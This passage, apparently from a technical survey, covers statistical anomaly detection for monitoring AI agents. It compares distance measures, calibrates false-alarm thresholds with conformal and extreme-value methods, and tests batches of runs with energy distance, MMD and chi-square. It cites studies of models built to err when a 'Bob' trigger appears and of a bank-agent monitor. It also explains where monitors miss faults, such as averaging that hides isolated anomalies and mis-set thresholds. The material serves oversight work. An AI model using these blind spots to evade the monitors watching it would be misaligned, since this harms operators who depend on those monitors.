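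The training objective can also reverse which distance performs better. Mahalanobis distance became popular in this field after Lee and colleagues (2018) used it on the activations of image classifiers. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, notes that researchers often prefer it to Euclidean distance because it takes the covariance into account. Kamoi and Kobayashi found this advantage on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with pictures of house numbers as the anomalies. The AUROC was 0.939 for Mahalanobis and 0.893 for Euclidean distance, and the gain came from the low-variance directions described earlier.

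They then tried networks that learn by comparing examples, so that similar images end up close together. In one test the normal data were handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection and the anomalies were letters and digits from another, EMNIST. In the other, the normal data were photographs of birds and the anomalies came from ImageNet. The AUROCs for a small network were:

| Training method | Characters, Mahalanobis | Characters, Euclidean | Birds, Mahalanobis | Birds, Euclidean |
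|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.807 | 0.475 | 0.602 | 0.527 |
| Prototypical Network | 0.803 | 0.847 | 0.620 | 0.557 |
| Matching Network | 0.575 | 0.724 | 0.641 | 0.535 |

Euclidean distance performs better on the characters with both kinds of comparison-trained network, by a wide margin with the Matching Network, but worse on the birds with all three networks. Kamoi and Kobayashi conclude that the low-variance directions don't always help to detect anomalies, and they advise caution with new architectures and datasets.

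The result is especially relevant to text embeddings because developers usually train text encoders to place similar passages close together. This makes the encoders more like the two comparison-trained networks than like an ordinary classifier. The 2018 result and most of the ImageNet evidence come from classifiers, so they're a weak reason to choose Mahalanobis distance for embeddings.

The ranking of distances can also depend on whether a detector was tuned on the kind of anomaly it is tested on. Lee and colleagues also measured distances at several layers of the network and combined them, with weights fitted to examples of anomalies. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this detector on a network trained on CIFAR-100, with photographs of scenes as the anomalies. When the weights were fitted to scenes, the detector's AUROC was 0.982. When they were fitted to house numbers, it fell to 0.434, worse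 than guessing. A simpler version with one average for all categories did about as well when fitted to scenes (0.984) but much better when fitted to house numbers (0.767).

### Tests on language models

The evidence from language models is more limited, and some of it compares Mahalanobis distance only with scores that aren't distances. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021), a study of how a language model's layers respond to odd sentences, cites earlier work in which Mahalanobis distance detected unfamiliar kinds of text better than scores based on the model's output probabilities. That result doesn't show that Mahalanobis distance would beat cosine distance on the same vectors.

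Naagarajan and Streif's comparison of activations with text is the most relevant one for agents, but it changed both the vector and the distance. Talur and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed, and in their test with 60 requests, ignoring the correlations worked better than the uncorrected Mahalanobis distance. The order was reversed in the ImageNet tests, and the shortage of data in the 60-request test explains the difference.

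Mechanistic anomaly detection is closer to behaviour monitoring, because it looks inside a model for signs that it is producing its answers in an unusual way. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses models built to make systematic errors when the prompt mentions "Bob" and to answer normally when it mentions "Alice". The vector for each question contains the outputs of small classifiers that read the activations at every layer. The baseline contains only Alice's easy questions, and the score is the Mahalanobis distance from their average. The test is whether this score separates Bob's hard questions from Alice's.

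That design is stricter than the image tests, because the normal cases in the test also differ from the baseline. An operator may well face the same difficulty, since the runs that are easy to verify are often the simple ones. The AUROC for this test would measure only whether Bob's questions have larger distances than Alice's. A threshold set on Alice's easy questions could still raise false alarms on most of her hard ones, whichever distance measure the test uses.

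*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) scores the same activations in several ways, so that a reader can separate the effect of the score from that of the vector. The scores include:

- Mahalanobis distance from the average of the trusted examples.
- Mahalanobis distance along only the directions with the most variance. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's main test, keeping only the top nine directions lowered the AUROC from 0.939 to 0.881.
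- The local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the area around a run is with how crowded it is around the run's neighbours. A legitimate but rare task type, whose few baseline runs are all widely spaced, gets a lower score than it would from nearest-neighbour distance alone.

The study also converts activations into the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation vector using a few active features from a large set. It then scores these features with either a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations or a count of active features that never appeared in the trusted data. A feature that never appeared there has no variance in the baseline, so it would make the distance infinite, as a tool that no baseline run called would. The same feature adds only one to the count.

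### How much the vector matters

Changing the vector often affects results more than changing the distance. *OODformer* (Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, 2021) used a vision transformer, an image network that relates every part of a picture to every other part. Cosine and Mahalanobis distance performed almost identically and Euclidean distance was worse, but the results varied by only about two points either way.

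They also kept the distance fixed and changed the network. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, the AUROC was 0.875 for a ResNet-50 and 0.991 for the largest transformer. A much smaller transformer reached 0.944, although its classification accuracy was the same as the ResNet's, 95.4%. Accuracy on the normal task is therefore a poor guide to how well a network's activations reveal anomalies.

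Part of that difference comes from extra training data. All the transformers were pre-trained on ImageNet, and a ResNet-50 also pre-trained on ImageNet reached 0.899. ImageNet contains many of the kinds of object that served as anomalies, so these networks had already trained on them. The remaining gap between the pre-trained ResNet-50 and the small transformer is still 0.045, about as large as the gap between Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance in Kamoi and Kobayashi's main test.

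The layer that supplies the vector also matters. *TrustMix* (2026) reports that in deeper networks, averaging the Mahalanobis distances from several intermediate layers gives a better signal than the last layer alone. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's main test, combining layers raised the AUROC from 0.939 to 0.984, but the combination again used known anomalies to fit the weights.

When the vectors are on a sensible scale and the baseline is large, L1, Euclidean, cosine and Mahalanobis distance mostly score within a few points of AUROC of each other, with Mahalanobis usually slightly ahead. Any one of three conditions can widen the gap to 15 points or more, sometimes with Mahalanobis behind: raw vectors of very uneven length, comparison-trained embeddings, or a small baseline.

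An operator can test only for the large gaps. About 20 anomalous runs per version give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result when the miss rates are 83.9% and 45.1%, as with raw and scaled vectors on ResNet-50. Distinguishing Euclidean from Mahalanobis distance, at 49.3% and 47.4%, would take more than 2,000 anomalous runs, even if both distances scored the same runs and disagreed on only a tenth of them. Few operators will ever have that many, so if two distances perform about equally on a few dozen known failures, it makes sense to keep the simpler one and put the remaining effort into the vector.

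## Setting the threshold for single runs

Liu and colleagues argue that the choice of threshold often affects a detector's behaviour more than the choice of statistic does, according to *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (Asadi, 2026), a paper on monitoring data streams.

Many operators use three standard deviations as the threshold out of habit. This works for a single measurement, because only about 0.3% of values on a bell curve lie further than that from the average. But Mahalanobis distances grow with the number of features. A threshold of 3 flags about 1.1% of normal runs with two features, 44% with nine and practically all of them with 36. Asadi found that a monitor with this threshold was no better than chance on data with 36 and 64 features.

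### Thresholds from a formula

The simplest replacement is the chi-squared threshold, such as 9.21 for two features and a 1% false alarm rate, or the corresponding F threshold if the covariance matrix is estimated from only a few hundred runs. These formulas need no held-out runs and give a threshold for any rate, however low.

Both formulas assume that normal runs follow a bell curve. Real data often have heavier tails, meaning extreme values are more common than the bell curve predicts. Müller and Hein checked the activations of two image networks along three directions and found much heavier tails. Counts of tool calls probably have heavy tails too, since a few legitimate conversations run far longer than the rest.

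Cerioli, Perrotta and Torti (2026), in *Calibration of robust covariance estimation under heavy tails*, use the Student-t family of distributions, whose tails get heavier as a number ν, the degrees of freedom, gets smaller. For two features, their result simplifies to

P(D² > d) = ((ν − 2) / (d + ν − 2))^(ν/2).

The table applies this to thresholds from the chi-squared formula, assuming that the operator knows the true averages and covariance matrix:

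| Normal runs | Intended rate 5% | Intended rate 1% | Intended rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Student-t, ν = 30 | 5.5% | 1.4% | 0.24% |
| Student-t, ν = 10 | 6.1% | 2.2% | 0.66% |
| Student-t, ν = 5 | 6.4% | 3.0% | 1.3% |

Heavy tails hardly matter when the target false-alarm rate is 5%, but at a target of 0.1% with ν = 5, the operator gets 13 times as many false alarms as intended. The formula gives a threshold of 13.8 for the 0.1% target, while the correct threshold is 44.5. An operator who checks the formula only at 5% could therefore wrongly conclude that it is accurate at 0.1%.

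An operator who knows ν can use the Student-t formula instead, but estimating ν takes a lot of data from the tail. For baselines that may contain bad observations, Cerioli and colleagues also tested estimating the covariance matrix from the most tightly clustered part of the data. With 50 observations, five features, ν = 3 and half of the data left out, they had to multiply the Student-t threshold by about 1.5. Their simulated corrections cover two to eight features, far fewer than a text embedding has.

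### The rank rule

Instead of using the formula, the operator can set the threshold from held-out normal runs, which were not used to build the baseline. The operator measures the distances of n such runs and sets the threshold at the largest distance.

If the threshold is the largest distance among n held-out normal runs, the expected false-alarm rate is 1/(n + 1). Nothing distinguishes a new normal run from the held-out ones, so its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 distances. It exceeds the threshold only if it is the largest. A 1% rate therefore needs 99 held-out runs, and a 0.1% rate needs 999. If the threshold is instead the k-th largest held-out distance, the expected rate is k/(n + 1).

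The argument uses nothing about how the operator calculated the distances, so it holds for any distance.

Naagarajan and Streif set their thresholds at quantiles of their successful runs. With 21 successes, the lowest false alarm rate they can expect is 1/22, or about 4.5%, so they have too few runs to set a threshold for a 1% rate.

If the threshold is the largest distance in the held-out set, a single bad run in that set will probably determine it, even with plenty of runs. Setting the threshold at the fifth largest of 499 distances is safer than setting it at the largest of 99, because it takes five bad runs to have the same effect.

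Tied distances also make the threshold hard to set. Suppose 3% of normal runs consist of a single call to the same tool. They all have the same cosine distance, and if that distance falls at the 1% threshold, the operator has to flag all of them or none.

Ties explain the silent monitors in *PrefixGuard*. Its monitors sort runs into a small number of risk levels, and so many successful calibration runs reached the highest level that alarms at that level alone would have exceeded the 10% budget. All 12 monitors on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, stayed silent for this reason. An earlier version of the calculation used less precise arithmetic, which let some tied scores trigger alarms and inflated several false-alarm rates.

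### How far one calibration can stray

The rate of 1/(n + 1) is an average over the sets of held-out runs that the operator might have collected. The operator has only one set, and its largest distance may be unusually small or large.

If the threshold is the largest distance among 100 held-out normal runs, there is a 5% chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 2.95%. This happens when none of the 100 runs falls among the most extreme 2.95% of normal distances, which has probability 0.9705^100, or about 5%. The average rate is 0.99%, and half of operators would get a rate below 0.69%. For a service with 1,000 normal runs a day, the average is about 10 false alarms a day, but 5% of operators would get about 30 or more every day until somebody recalibrates the monitor.

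Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the whole distribution, which they take from earlier work. If the threshold is the k-th largest of n distances and there are no ties, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. The table shows what this means for an intended rate of 1%:

| Held-out normal runs | Threshold | Middle 90% of true false-alarm rates |
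|---|---|---|
| 99 | Largest | 0.05% to 2.98% |
| 499 | 5th largest | 0.40% to 1.8% |
| 999 | 10th largest | 0.54% to 1.6% |
| 9,999 | 100th largest | 0.84% to 1.2% |

The relative error of the estimated false-alarm rate is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of held-out runs at or beyond the threshold. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to the same relative precision as a rate of 1% therefore takes ten times as many held-out runs.

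An operator can also be more certain of staying below a target false-alarm rate by accepting more misses. If the threshold is the largest distance among 299 normal runs, the operator can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 1%, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. The false-alarm rate then averages 0.33%. In the earlier example with two bell curves, where anomalous runs lie 1.5 standard deviations beyond normal ones, lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.33% cuts detection from about 20% to 11%.

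### What conformal p-values guarantee

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that attach error guarantees to the scores of any model. For anomaly detection, it turns the rank rule into a p-value for each run:

p = (1 + number of held-out normal runs with at least as large a distance) / (n + 1).

If two of 99 held-out runs have at least as large a distance as the new run, p is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.03. The operator raises an alarm when p is at most the intended false-alarm rate. This gives the same alarms as a threshold at the corresponding rank, but a p-value is easier to interpret than a raw distance because it can be compared across distance measures. For example, a p-value of 0.03 from a cosine distance of 0.016 can be compared with a p-value of 0.01 from a Mahalanobis distance of 4.5.

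*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states that the chance of a normal run raising an alarm is at most the chosen rate, largely regardless of which anomaly score the operator uses. This guarantee requires normal runs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the held-out and new runs would not change the probabilities.

Bates and colleagues point out that this guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so the unlucky operator can still have a rate of 2.95%. They propose larger p-values that are valid for a chosen share of operators, such as 90%. With 1,000 held-out runs, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. An operator who wants a 0.1% false-alarm rate with this assurance would never get an alarm. But the assurance covers all thresholds at once, so the operator can safely choose one after looking at the results.

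Like any fixed false-alarm rate, the guarantee does not determine how often the test detects anomalous runs. The p-values of different runs are also not independent, because they share one set of held-out runs. This dependence matters when an operator combines the p-values to test a batch.

Exchangeability fails easily in practice. If the 100 held-out runs are five attempts at each of 20 tasks, and attempts at the same task have nearly identical distances, they are equivalent to about 20 independent runs. A run on a new task then has about a 1/21 (4.8%) chance of exceeding the largest held-out distance, instead of 1%. Holding out one run per task avoids this.

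Changes after deployment are harder to avoid. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, sets conformal thresholds on the highest smoothed score in each run. It notes that hardware wear, operator behaviour and sensor drift change the data, so the guarantee doesn't strictly hold in deployment. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports that the scores of robots' successful runs looked similar on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. That is a reason to try an old threshold on new tasks, but not a guarantee that it will work, since Dubey's monitor raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs when the language model changed.

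Later theory relaxes the requirement somewhat. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) reviews results by Oliveira and colleagues, who prove that the conformal method still works for many kinds of non-exchangeable data if the operator accepts a weaker guarantee. Xu and Xie similarly limit how far the error rate can deviate from its target. These results can help when successive runs resemble one another, but they can't make an old threshold reliable after an arbitrary change in the agent, because the old runs don't show how the new ones will behave.

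### Fitting the tail for very low false-alarm rates

With n held-out runs, the rank rule can't give an expected false-alarm rate below 1/(n + 1), so a rate of 0.01% takes at least 9,999 runs. Extreme-value theory can be used to extrapolate from fewer. *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) describes the theorem behind this method. For a wide range of original distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high enough level approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution.

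The usual procedure, called peaks over threshold, has four steps:

1. Choose an initial level u that only a few per cent of the held-out normal distances exceed.
2. Subtract u from each of the N distances above it.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the results. It has a scale σ and a shape γ, which is larger for heavier tails.
4. For an intended rate q and n held-out runs, set the threshold at u + (σ/γ) × [(qn/N)^(−γ) − 1].

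In the heavy-tailed example with two features and ν = 5, suppose 25 of 500 held-out runs have squared distances above 6.94. The true tail has σ = 3.98 and γ = 0.4. With these values, the formula gives 44.5, the exact threshold for a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

The operator has to estimate γ from 25 numbers, with a typical error of about 0.28. If the estimate is 0.12, the threshold falls to about 27 and the true false-alarm rate is 0.32%. If it is 0.68, the threshold rises to about 85 and the rate is 0.02%. These figures hold σ fixed, which exaggerates the range somewhat. Raising u makes the Pareto curve a better approximation, as *Beyond Static Thresholds* (2025) notes, but leaves fewer distances to fit. The fit sometimes fails completely, as it did for some of the methods in the 2024 paper on industrial processes.

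Asadi tested this procedure on public datasets. The score is how unlikely a record is under a mixture of bell curves fitted to normal data. The results for five of the seven datasets were:

| Dataset | Features | False alarms, 1% intended | Detection | False alarms, 0.1% intended | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD-http | 3 | 0.96% | 100% | 0.01% | 100% |
| Mammography | 6 | 1.08% | 34% | 0.16% | 20% |
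| Pendigits | 16 | 1.12% | 19% | 0.16% | 1% |
| Satellite | 36 | 1.78% | 61% | 0.38% | 51% |
| Optdigits | 64 | 4.13% | 15% | 1.21% | 1% |

The false-alarm rates are close to the intended ones with few features but up to 12 times too high with 64. Asadi attributes this to the mixture model fitting badly in high dimensions. Part of the cause may be that Asadi set the thresholds using the mixture model's training data, where scores are too small.

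On Pendigits, the score has an AUROC of 0.969, but it detects only 19% of anomalies when the threshold is set for a 1% false-alarm rate, and 1% when it is set for 0.1%. An operator who needs a very low false-alarm rate should therefore compare how many anomalies each distance detects at that rate.

Tail fitting also can't account for kinds of normal run that are missing from the sample. If a wholesale customer places a 300-item order once a quarter, a sample of 500 runs that doesn't include one can't show how large the distance for that run will be.

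### One threshold for every task type

A single threshold can give very different false alarm rates for different kinds of task. Suppose 90% of runs are short tasks and 10% are long ones, which tend to have larger distances. If the threshold gives an overall false alarm rate of 1% but only 0.1% of short tasks exceed it, short tasks contribute 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.09 percentage points of the overall rate. Long tasks contribute the other 0.91 points, and since they make up a tenth of the runs, 9.1% of them raise false alarms.

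Out of 1,000 normal runs a day, about nine of the ten false alarms would come from the 100 long tasks. If the anomalies for each type of task lie 1.5 standard deviations beyond its normal runs, as in the bell-curve example, the monitor would detect about 57% of anomalous long tasks but only 6% of anomalous short ones. With a 1% false-alarm rate for each type, it would detect 20% of both.

Applying the rank rule to each type separately fixes this. *GridAnchor* (2026), which checks the claims that AI agents managing electricity grids send one another, similarly calibrates its conformal test separately for each class of claim. The guarantee then holds within each class, though still only on average over calibrations.

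Setting a separate threshold for each task type takes many more runs. With eight task types, a 1% false-alarm rate requires 8 × 99 = 792 held-out runs, and a type that makes up 0.5% of traffic would reach 99 runs only after about 19,800 runs in total. Naagarajan and Streif's 21 successes consist of 16 airline runs and five retail runs, so separate thresholds would have expected false-alarm rates of at least 5.9% for airline runs and 16.7% for retail runs.

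There are cheaper compromises:

- Accept a higher rate for rare types. With 19 held-out runs the expected rate is 5%, and for a type with five runs a day that is one false alarm every four days.
- Divide each distance by the median distance for its task type, then use one threshold for all types. A few dozen runs are enough to estimate a median. The rates will be even only if the distances of all types have the same shape once rescaled, and long tasks may well have heavier tails.
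- Merge rare types that have similar distances, and keep separate thresholds only for the common ones.

### Checking a threshold before use

The held-out runs used to set a threshold can't also test it. If the threshold is the largest of their 99 distances, none of those runs can trigger a false alarm. The operator needs a fresh set of normal runs, preferably from a later week so that the test also covers recent changes in the agent or its customers.

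The fresh set gives an estimate of the false-alarm rate, and a confidence interval shows how precise that estimate is. With an intended rate of 1%, an operator should expect about five alarms in 500 fresh runs. If there are five, the 95% interval is 0.3% to 2.3%, so the true rate could still be twice the intended one. If there are 12, the interval is 1.2% to 4.2%, and the threshold is too low. No alarms in 300 runs would mean, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. The operator should make the same calculation for each common task type, and should collect another fresh set if they then move the threshold.

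To estimate the detection rate, the operator can inject anomalies. For a monitor that reads logs, editing the records of good runs is enough, for example by deleting the customer look-up or repeating a failed call ten times. Edited records have no activations, so a monitor that reads activations needs real runs with a deliberate fault, such as a tool that returns nothing. If the monitor detects 14 of 20 injected anomalies, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 88%.

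Injected anomalies represent only the faults that somebody thought of, so the detection rate for real faults may be lower. An operator can vary the size of the anomalies, for example by repeating the failed call three times, then ten, then 30, to find the smallest fault that the monitor usually detects. Running the same anomalies through two distances, each with its own 1% threshold, shows which faults each distance misses.

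Operators of monitors that score every step also have to count detections fairly. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* cites two studies showing that "point-adjusted" scores overstate the performance of detectors that are close to random. These scores count a single alarm anywhere in an anomalous stretch as detecting every step in it. A monitor that raises alarms at random on 1% of steps has about a 40% chance of raising at least one in a 50-step stretch, so its reported detection rate would be about 40% with a false-alarm rate of only 1%. Measuring both rates over whole runs avoids this overstatement.

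## Comparing a batch of runs with the baseline

Some faults change each run by less than the normal variation between runs. For example, the agent whose runs average 20 thousand tokens, with a standard deviation of 4 thousand, might use 5% more after an update. A single-run monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate has its threshold at about 29.3 thousand tokens, and the update raises the share of runs above it only from 1% to 1.9%.

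The average of 400 runs has a standard deviation of 4/√400 = 0.2 thousand, compared with 4 thousand for a single run. A rise of 1 thousand is therefore five standard deviations, and a test of the average detects it more than 99% of the time. This assumes that the operator knows the baseline average exactly. If they estimated it from 500 runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 4 × √(1/400 + 1/500) = 0.27 thousand, and the detection rate falls to about 92%.

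However, averaging hides isolated faults. If one of the 400 runs uses 60 thousand tokens, ten standard deviations above normal, the batch average rises by only 0.1 thousand, which is half the standard deviation of that average. A batch test therefore doesn't replace a test on single runs.

Very large batches make even trivial changes detectable. With 40,000 runs, a 0.5% rise in tokens is five times the standard deviation of the batch average. An alarm should therefore report the size of the change as well as the evidence for it, and the operator should decide in advance how large a change must be to warrant investigation.

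### Distances between averages

The simplest batch test averages the vectors in the batch and measures the distance from that average to the baseline average, using any of the single-run formulas. With Mahalanobis distance, this is Hotelling's T-squared test. If the operator knows the baseline exactly, T-squared is the squared distance multiplied by the number of runs in the batch, and the chi-squared threshold is the same as for a single run.

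This makes the shift to run A, the long job in the usual proportions, much easier to detect. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 4.2, and the single-run monitor detected 22% of runs centred there. In a batch of five, the shift counts as 5 × 4.2 = 21, and the monitor detects it about 95% of the time. Batches also counteract dilution. With 1,000 features, the monitor detected a fixed shift with a squared length of 20 in only 3% of single runs. In batches of six, the same shift counts as 120, and the monitor detects it a little more than half the time.

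A distance between averages can't detect changes that cancel out. Suppose that after a prompt change, half of an agent's replies become curt and the other half rambling, but their average length stays the same. The distance between the average lengths is then zero, however large the batch. Detecting the change requires a distance that compares all the runs in the two sets.

### Distances between whole distributions

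Energy distance compares how far runs lie from those in the other set with how far they lie from those in their own set. If X and X′ are random baseline runs and Y and Y′ are random new runs, then

energy distance = 2 × E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖,

where E means the average over all such pairs and ‖ ‖ is Euclidean distance. If the two distributions are identical, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. Otherwise it is positive.

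Suppose every baseline run sits at 0 on some scale, and the new runs split evenly between −1 and +1. Each baseline run is 1 away from each new run, so the first term, which is twice that distance, is 2. Baseline runs are 0 apart. Two random new runs are 0 apart half the time and 2 apart the other half, an average of 1. The energy distance is 2 − 0 − 1 = 1, even though both groups average 0.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) has the same structure but uses a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two runs are:

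MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 × E k(X, Y).

The kernel determines which differences affect MMD². If k multiplies matching features and adds the products, MMD² is the squared Euclidean distance between the averages, which is zero in the example above. A common alternative is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2w²), which falls towards zero as two runs move apart. The width w sets how quickly it falls. With w = 1, MMD² in the example is 0.35. With w = 100, the kernel is close to 1 for every pair of runs, and MMD² is below 0.00000001. Setting the width far too high is therefore much like comparing averages.

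Energy distance has no kernel width to set, which is one reason *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* uses it. Like the Euclidean distance it is built on, it depends on the units of each measurement. Energy distance and MMD are usually a little less sensitive than a distance between averages when only the average changes.

### The permutation test

An estimated energy distance or MMD is almost never exactly zero, even when nothing has changed, and no simple formula gives its threshold. A permutation test gets the null distribution from the data. For 500 baseline runs and 400 new ones, it works as follows:

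1. Calculate the distance between the two sets.
2. Pool all 900 runs and shuffle them.
3. Deal the first 500 into a pretend baseline and the other 400 into a pretend new batch.
4. Calculate the distance between the two pretend sets.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 999 shuffled distances.
6. Add one to the number of shuffled distances that are at least as large as the real one, and divide by 1,000. This is the p-value.
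7. Raise an alarm if the p-value is at most the intended false-alarm rate.

If nothing has changed, the labels "baseline" and "new" are arbitrary, so the rank rule applies here and its false-alarm rate is correct for any distance.

Very small batches can't produce an alarm. When three runs are compared with three, the six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. Swapping the two groups doesn't change the distance, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 10%. With five runs against five there are 252 splits, and the smallest p-value is 0.8%. Computing time is rarely a problem, because the program calculates the 404,550 distances between pairs of runs once and reuses them in every shuffle.

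Where the same prompts or task types appear in both sets, the program can shuffle the runs within each prompt or type, calculate a distance for each and add up the distances. *Behavioral Fingerprints* does this with its fixed prompts. For the shop's agent, this would prevent an alarm caused only by more customers asking for refunds this week. The operator can track the mix of requests separately.

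The labels must also be arbitrary for whole units, so repeated attempts at the same task should stay together when the labels are shuffled, as in leave-one-out scoring. Shuffling the attempts separately makes the shuffled sets too alike and causes false alarms.

### Distances between frequency vectors

When the behaviour vector is a set of shares, such as how often an agent calls each tool, a batch has a single frequency vector, and several simple distances apply. Suppose an agent's calls normally go to three tools in the shares 75%, 20% and 5%, and a new batch has 400 calls. The table compares two possible changes:

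| Distance from 75/20/5 | New shares 70/20/10 | New shares 80/15/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (percentage points) | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Sum of absolute gaps, or L1 (percentage points) | 10 | 10 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.0047 | 0.0022 |
| Chi-square | 21.3 | 6.3 |

Euclidean and L1 distance treat the two changes as equal, because each moves five percentage points from one tool to another. The chi-square statistic doesn't, because it divides each squared gap by the number of calls expected:

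χ² = Σ (observed − expected)²/expected.

For the first change, the expected counts are 300, 80 and 20 and the observed counts are 280, 80 and 40, so χ² = 400/300 + 0 + 400/20 = 21.3. For the second change, χ² = 400/300 + 400/80 = 6.3. The 1% threshold for three tools is 9.21, so only the first change raises an alarm. A rise from 5% to 10% in a rare tool's share is much stronger evidence of a change than a five-point rise in a common tool's share, because the count of a rare tool normally varies less.

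Euclidean distance would miss both changes. Each produces a distance of 7.1 points, just below the correct 1% threshold of about 7.5 points for 400 calls from this agent.

The Euclidean distance between two frequency vectors is also an MMD, with a kernel that equals one when two choices are the same and zero otherwise. *AgentProv* (2026) uses this kernel to check which model an API provider really serves, based on the model's tool choices. Any difference in tool choices is detectable with enough samples, as *AgentProv* points out, but one distance can need far more samples than another.

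Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the two frequency vectors and measures how far each lies from that average, using logarithms of the ratios between shares. For small changes it behaves much like chi-square, though less sharply here. Its main advantage is that it stays finite when the new batch contains a tool missing from the baseline, where the chi-square formula above would divide by zero.

Very rare tools also cause false alarms with chi-square. If a tool normally receives one call in 10,000, its expected count in a batch of 400 calls is 0.04. One legitimate call adds (1 − 0.04)²/0.04 = 23 to the statistic and raises an alarm, which happens in about 4% of normal batches. Grouping rare tools helps here too, as does setting the threshold with a permutation test.

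The formula also assumes that the baseline shares are exact. If they come from only 400 earlier calls, they are as uncertain as the new ones. The statistic is then about twice as large as it should be, and about 10% of normal batches exceed 9.21 instead of 1%. Pearson's chi-square test for two samples fixes this by comparing both sets of counts with their pooled shares. For the change to 70/20/10, it gives 7.4 with 400 calls on each side, which is too low to raise an alarm, and 17.9 with 4,000 baseline calls, which is high enough.

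Dependent calls can cause false alarms even if the baseline is perfect. Calls from the same conversation tend to resemble one another, so 400 calls carry less information than 400 independent calls would. In the extreme case where each conversation calls one tool four times, the batch contains only 100 independent choices. The statistic is then four times too large, and about 32% of normal batches raise an alarm. Dependence can also make the test miss more anomalies. For example, if an agent looks up the customer exactly once in every conversation, its shares vary less than they would with independent calls. In either case, the operator can use a permutation test that shuffles whole conversations.

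### Matching the sample sizes

All of these distances are larger, on average, when the batches are smaller. When nothing is wrong, the agent in the example is typically about 3 points from its baseline in Euclidean distance with a batch of 400 calls, and about 6 points with a batch of 100. A threshold calibrated for one batch size is therefore wrong for another.

A simulation in *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) shows how serious the error can be. *Recursive Governance* proposes a monitor for banks that use AI agents. The monitor embeds the reasoning an agent writes before it acts, averages the embeddings of an approved set of runs, and measures the cosine distance from that average to the average of the agent's latest 100 runs. The approved set has 500 runs for the agents that could do the most damage.

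A common way to set the threshold is to split the 500 approved runs randomly in half, measure the distance between the two halves' averages, and repeat. The operator then sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of these distances, aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate. In the simulation, this threshold flagged roughly 90% of normal cases.

The two halves of the baseline tend to be closer to each other than a normal batch is to the full baseline, because the variance of the difference between two averages is proportional to the sum of one over each sample size. For the halves, this sum is 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008. In use, the monitor compares the average of 500 baseline runs with the average of a batch of 100, so the sum is 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012, or 50% more. The distances for normal batches are therefore about 50% larger than the ones that set the threshold.

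A 50% error has such a large effect because distances cluster near their average in high dimensions, which is called distance concentration. The simulated embeddings have 128 dimensions, so the 95th percentile of the normal distances is only about 21% above their average, and a 50% increase pushes almost every normal batch over the threshold. If chance deviations are equally large in every direction, the expected false-alarm rate is about 94%, close to the simulated figure. With one feature, the same mistake would raise the rate from 5% to only 11%.

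Narayanan and Nagaraj's remedy is a matched bootstrap, which imitates the real comparison:

1. Draw 500 runs at random from the approved set, allowing repeats, and average them.
2. Separately draw 100 runs in the same way and average them.
3. Record the cosine distance between the two averages.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and set the threshold at the 95th percentile.

A permutation test avoids the same mistake automatically, because every shuffle keeps the original sample sizes. The bootstrap's advantage is that it gives one threshold in advance for every later window of 100 runs.

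The mismatch can also make a threshold too loose. For less critical agents, the approved set has only 50 runs. Splitting it in half gives 1/25 + 1/25 = 0.08, while comparing the full set with a batch of 100 runs gives 1/50 + 1/100 = 0.03. For one such agent, the half-split threshold was 0.126 and the matched one about 0.052. The simulation had altered this agent's reasoning, and the change looked far milder against the half-split threshold than against the matched one.

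With the matched thresholds, all ten unaltered agents stayed below their thresholds, and all seven altered agents had distances 3.3 to 8.3 times their thresholds. This is limited support for the matched thresholds because the embeddings are random vectors, the alteration was large, and each agent appears once. Even with exactly right calibration, the intended false-alarm rates of 1% to 10% give about a 55% chance of no false alarms among ten normal agents. The case against the half-split is much stronger because it follows from arithmetic as well as from the simulation.

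The bootstrap also assumes that new runs are independent and resemble the approved ones. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that real runs may be correlated over time or drift slowly, which would make the threshold too low.

### Has the provider changed the model?

The best evidence on how the choice of distance affects batch tests comes from a different task, detecting whether an API provider has altered a language model. Users often can't tell when a provider has done this, for example by storing the weights at lower precision to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests for such changes by comparing a batch of outputs from the API with a batch from the original model.

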